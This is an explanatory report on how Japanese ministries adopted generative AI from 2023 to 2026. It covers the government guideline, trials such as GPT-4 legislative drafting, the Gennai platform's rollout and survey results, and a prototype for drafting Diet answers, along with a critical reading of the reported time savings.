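The guideline also fills the agreement's gap on errors. Under its model rules, officials should check accuracy and sources as far as the risk requires, and correct or delete problematic wording. They remain accountable for decisions based on AI output and, if necessary, should rephrase the text in words they can explain themselves. This partly addresses Governor Hirai's objection to answers that nobody in the office had thought through, but an official can rephrase a paragraph without thinking much about it.

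The model rules repeat the privacy commission's 2023 advice on prompts almost word for word. They also warn that a chat with an AI system may become an official record if staff share it within the organisation.

#### When the rules took effect

The original guideline applied in full to systems that ministries bought or used from April 2026, the start of fiscal 2026. Ministries were to follow it as far as possible before then and to start setting up the new posts and procedures in fiscal 2025.

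Under its supplementary provisions, most of the 2026 revision took effect on 1 September 2026. Ministries had until 30 June, 18 days after the Board adopted the revision, to set out the measures required of their chief AI officers. From 1 July the arrangements for oversight and for reporting serious problems also covered AI agents, which can carry out tasks with some independence, and systems that generate video. If a system lets staff build agents that act without anyone judging the output, the ministry must either restrict this or require staff to report such an agent before they start using it.

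## Trials of generative AI in the ministries

The first ministry trial came before the agreement. In April 2023 the agriculture ministry planned to use ChatGPT to revise its online manuals on how to apply for subsidies and other public support. The rules change every year, so staff had to update thousands of web pages, according to The Decoder's *Japanese government tests ChatGPT for website updates* (2023), which relayed a Bloomberg report. The ministry also hoped to make the manuals easier to read. It allowed staff to enter only public information into the chatbot.

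The Decoder reported neither the number of users nor the results. The risk of leaks was low because the ministry was going to publish the text anyway. Errors were a bigger risk. The model's training data ended in September 2021, so staff had to supply each new rule and check that the revised page matched it.

### The workshop of June 2023

On 26 June 2023 the Cabinet Bureau of Personnel Affairs held a workshop on generative AI for 43 people from 19 ministries and agencies. The Bureau, which had measured how late officials worked on Diet answers, wanted to make office work more efficient and improve public services. The Digital Agency provided the room and technical help, according to its *Workshop on the Use of Generative AI to Promote Workplace Reform*. Participants pooled ideas in the morning and spent the afternoon testing whether a model could carry them out.

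They were not expecting to leave with finished tools. Osugi (2023), in *Hands-On Session for Building ChatGPT into Work*, told them that an afternoon would probably be too short to complete anything, and that nobody could know the value of an idea before testing it. The Agency's AI team had prepared three examples, each with a known weakness:

- One tool answered questions about the law on personal identification numbers. The official commentary was too long for the model, so the team had GPT summarise it section by section, which could lose important details.
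- Another attached labels to descriptions of administrative procedures. It did badly with vague labels, such as a polite word for a death in the family.
- A third turned descriptions of procedures into lists of steps, but the descriptions often left out what the application form asked for.

Osugi's slides also show that the Agency already had its own test environment, which ran OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud. The Agency logged every prompt and response so it could check whether staff had sent confidential information. In the worst case, it could identify the person by matching the log with network records. A ministry whose staff used the public ChatGPT website had no comparable record of what they typed.

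### The reported arrangement with Microsoft

A month later, newspapers reported a much larger plan. Microsoft would supply the Digital Agency with generative AI for a year at a cost of about 300 million yen, then just over US$2 million. From that autumn, officials would use it to draft Diet answers, prepare minutes and analyse statistics. Asia Business Daily's *Writing National Assembly Response with ChatGPT*, relaying reports from the Mainichi and Nikkei newspapers, said Microsoft would run the service on secure equipment in Japan so that it could handle confidential information. w.media's *Microsoft to Offer ChatGPT to Japanese Government for Clerical Work* (2023) identified the main model as GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable.

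The two accounts differ on how firm the plan was. Asia Business Daily described a decision and a contract, while w.media wrote that Microsoft was "reportedly considering" the offer.

It is unclear whether the arrangement went ahead as reported. The Agency used GPT-4 that autumn, but it had already been running OpenAI's models on Azure before the reports appeared. A budget sheet the Agency published in December 2023 for an outsourced "generative AI verification environment" names no supplier. The Agency later built its own platform on software from Amazon's cloud business and offered chat models from Amazon and Anthropic, so Microsoft did not become the main supplier of the chat service that officials use today.

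### GPT-4 and legislative drafting

Between June and October 2023, 12 members of the Agency's staff contributed 24 experiments on whether language models could help officials prepare legislation. With some earlier attempts, this made about 30. The examples used the text of existing laws and short outlines of planned changes. On 27 October the Digital Agency presented the results to a working group on digital legislation. They included these five tasks:

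| Task | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest questions that a planned bill might raise | GPT-4 | General and rather shallow, but useful for finding ideas |
| Draw a flowchart of when a ministry must consult the public on a rule | GPT-4 | A readable chart with gaps and some wrong references |
| Write the articles of a law from a short outline | GPT-4 | Too little detail and poor fit with existing law |
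| Find a legal definition and follow its cross-reference | GPT-4 connected to a database of laws | Quotations that matched the law |
| Find laws in which "plan" means something the government draws up | GPT-3.5 with a keyword search | A quick list, but not a complete one |

The failed draft law shows how fluent text can hide errors. Its outline described a new exemption for experimental radio stations that use phones and Wi-Fi equipment, but GPT-4 produced neatly numbered articles that required a permit from a "Ministry of Information and Communications", which Japan does not have. Any official in the field would notice that, but a reference to the wrong paragraph is much easier to miss. More detailed instructions improved the drafts, though staff sometimes felt they could have written the articles faster themselves.

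People with experience of legislative work checked the output and found several cases that needed correction. The Agency concluded that users must know the subject well enough to judge an answer, and that plausible wording makes judging it harder. It recommended combining human review with conventional rule-based software.

The Agency described its positive findings as an impression. Staff chose their own examples, and the results include no timings or error rates. The experiments were enough to identify which ideas deserved more work, but not to estimate how many hours a ministry would save.

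The most useful lesson was to connect the model to the text of the law. The Agency has since built Lawsy, a tool that looks up legislation and writes a report citing its sources. An official drafting a ministerial ordinance in 2025 reported that Lawsy's suggestions removed the need to look up each point separately. The 2023 failures came from using GPT-4 with simple prompts and are a poor guide to what current models can do.

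### The technical validation of 2023–24

From December 2023 to March 2024, the Agency ran a broader trial with staff from central ministries and some local governments. The staff used a chat application that offered several language models, while a separate part of the trial tested particular uses of AI. The Agency wanted to learn how officials should use the technology, which services it could improve and how large the benefit might be, according to its *In fiscal 2023, we conducted a technology validation for the appropriate use*.

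That overview does not give the number of participants, the class of information they could enter, or any figures for time saved or errors. The questionnaire results are in a separate report. The Agency also published sample prompts and test cases. It left the test cases largely unedited because it was still working out how to test generated text and how thorough the tests should be.

The Digital Agency's *In fiscal 2024, we conducted technical verification and environmental improvements* describes a second round of trials, in which the Agency also worked on secure environments for ministries. By September 2025 about 90% of government bodies were using generative AI. They had reported no incidents, according to MLex's *Japan foresees widespread government GenAI use by 2027* (2026), which summarised a Digital Agency survey. This is only mildly reassuring, because ministries may have had incidents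 they did not notice.

### Gennai in the Digital Agency

In May 2025 the Agency opened its own AI platform, Gennai (a play on "gen AI"), to all of its roughly 1,200 staff. Staff could enter class 2 information into it. Besides a general chat tool, the platform had programs for particular jobs, such as searching past Diet answers and proofreading official documents.

The Digital Agency used the platform's logs to measure use over the first three months. About 950 people, or four in five staff, used Gennai at least once, and together they used it more than 65,000 times. Regular use was much less common. Between 292 and 385 people used it in any one week, at most about a third of the staff. About 180 people used it at least 100 times, and almost as many used it fewer than five times.

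Half of the division directors did not use the tool. Directors typically review their staff's writing, so some probably judged AI-assisted drafts with little experience of the tool's errors.

The Agency also surveyed staff, and 79% of the 110 respondents said Gennai made their work at least somewhat more efficient. They liked it for summaries, translation and thinking through ideas. Some complained that it presented false information as fact, or answered wrongly even when they had told it where to look. Others found the models out of date compared with those they used at home.

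One complaint was that the search tool relied on published minutes, which for some committees appeared more than a month after the meeting. An official drafting a Diet answer could therefore search for the government's position and miss what a minister had told a committee the week before.

### The extension to other ministries

On 2 October 2025 the Agency announced that it would cooperate with OpenAI. It planned to give its own staff a tool based on OpenAI's latest models and to consider developing an application with the company. Other ministries could follow as early as fiscal 2026, once the services were secure enough, according to Jiji Press's *Japan Digital Agency to Cooperate with OpenAI* (2025). OpenAI intended to seek approval under ISMAP, the government's cloud security scheme.

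The extension to other ministries went ahead, but the main chat tool did not at first include OpenAI's models. The list that the Digital Agency published on 29 May 2026 has four chat models for officials to choose from, three from Anthropic and one from Amazon. The Agency had also signed contracts with five Japanese companies to try their models, partly to reduce the state's dependence on foreign suppliers.

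A few hundred officials in selected ministries began using Gennai in January 2026, according to a case study by Apolitical, a network for public servants. The agriculture ministry's headquarters joined in March, almost three years after its plan for the online manuals. By the end of May, about 100,000 people had access, including staff of the Supreme Court and the lower house secretariat. The Agency planned to extend the trial to about 180,000 people. The economy ministry, whose minister had argued for ChatGPT early in 2023, was in the last group.

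Officials can now use AI with many of the documents that the 2023 agreement kept out of public chatbots. Gennai accepts class 2 information, although each ministry sets its own limits. The Digital Agency explained in September 2026 that the contracts bar model providers from training on what officials enter, and that the processing takes place in Japan. These terms resemble those the newspapers described in July 2023, but the supplementary budget for the government's AI programme was 4.4 billion yen, nearly 15 times the reported price of the Microsoft arrangement.

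According to Apolitical, the Agency has come to believe that chat tools alone bring little fundamental improvement and that ministries need to redesign their work around AI. On 20 October 2026 it began giving officials tools to build AI agents for jobs such as searching files, analysing data and writing a report. *Gennai Begins Offering an AI Agent Environment* (Akinai, 2026) reported that a more advanced version would follow around December. Ministries plan to move from the trial to full use in fiscal 2027 and pay for it from their own budgets.

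### What the reported time savings show

The first survey across the ministries drew 6,439 replies. Gennai saved each user an estimated average of 1.83 hours a week, and 54.4% of respondents felt they saved at least an hour, according to AiSeek's *71.7% of Respondents Satisfied with Gennai* (2026), a summary of the Agency's October release. While 71.7% were satisfied with the platform, 31.2% hardly or never used it. If both figures cover the same respondents, some of the satisfied staff barely used it.

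Such surveys are good for learning which tasks staff want help with and what stops them from using a tool. Specific estimates can also be informative. In the 2025 survey, one official reported saving about ten minutes each time Gennai turned notes into meeting minutes. But even a careful official may struggle to remember how long a task used to take, or forget to subtract the time spent correcting the AI's draft.

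Survey respondents do not necessarily resemble those who don't respond. In the 2025 survey, 73% of respondents reported using Gennai at least several times a week, but according to the logs, no more than about a third of the staff used it in any week. The replies came disproportionately from regular users. The 2026 survey reached fewer than 4% of the 180,000 officials in the trial, so the evidence does not support multiplying 1.83 hours by 180,000 to get a total.

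AI may also save one official time while adding to another's work. A junior employee can produce a draft faster and leave a superior to find the mistakes. Some respondents feared that work would shift from colleagues who could not use AI to those who could. Others spent longer on a task after starting to use AI but felt they were doing it better, which would count as a failure if only hours were measured. The satisfaction figure is better evidence that many users like Gennai than that ministries get more done, although the Agency took it as confirmation that AI was working in government.

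### Drafting Diet answers

The tools now help with Diet answers. In March 2026 the Agency brought together the Gennai tools useful for the task, including the one for searching past answers. It also commissioned a dedicated application from NTT Docomo Business, a telecoms and IT company, and released a prototype at the end of October.

The prototype analyses a lawmaker's question, searches earlier answers and drafts a reply. It can also predict follow-up questions and check for contradictions, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI Helps Draft Diet Answers* (2026). The Agency made it available to about 180,000 officials for testing during the autumn session of the Diet, and recruited 102 staff from 16 ministries who had experience of the work to evaluate it. The Agency planned a full launch for the ordinary session in January 2027, according to AiSeek's *Digital Agency Offers Prototype AI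 for Drafting Diet Answers* (2026).

The Agency warns users that the application may produce convincing but false statements. Past minutes also help little with a new bill, for which officials have to supply the facts and the minister has to decide on a position. If the application relies on the same delayed minutes as the earlier search tool, it may also miss the most recent answers, which are the ones a lawmaker is likely to quote.

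The evaluators are judging how useful and accurate the drafts are. The government could repeat its late-2022 survey of officials' working hours to find out whether the application reduces late-night work. Ministries would learn more by comparing similar sessions with and without the application, counting the time spent on checks, than by asking officials how much time they think they saved.
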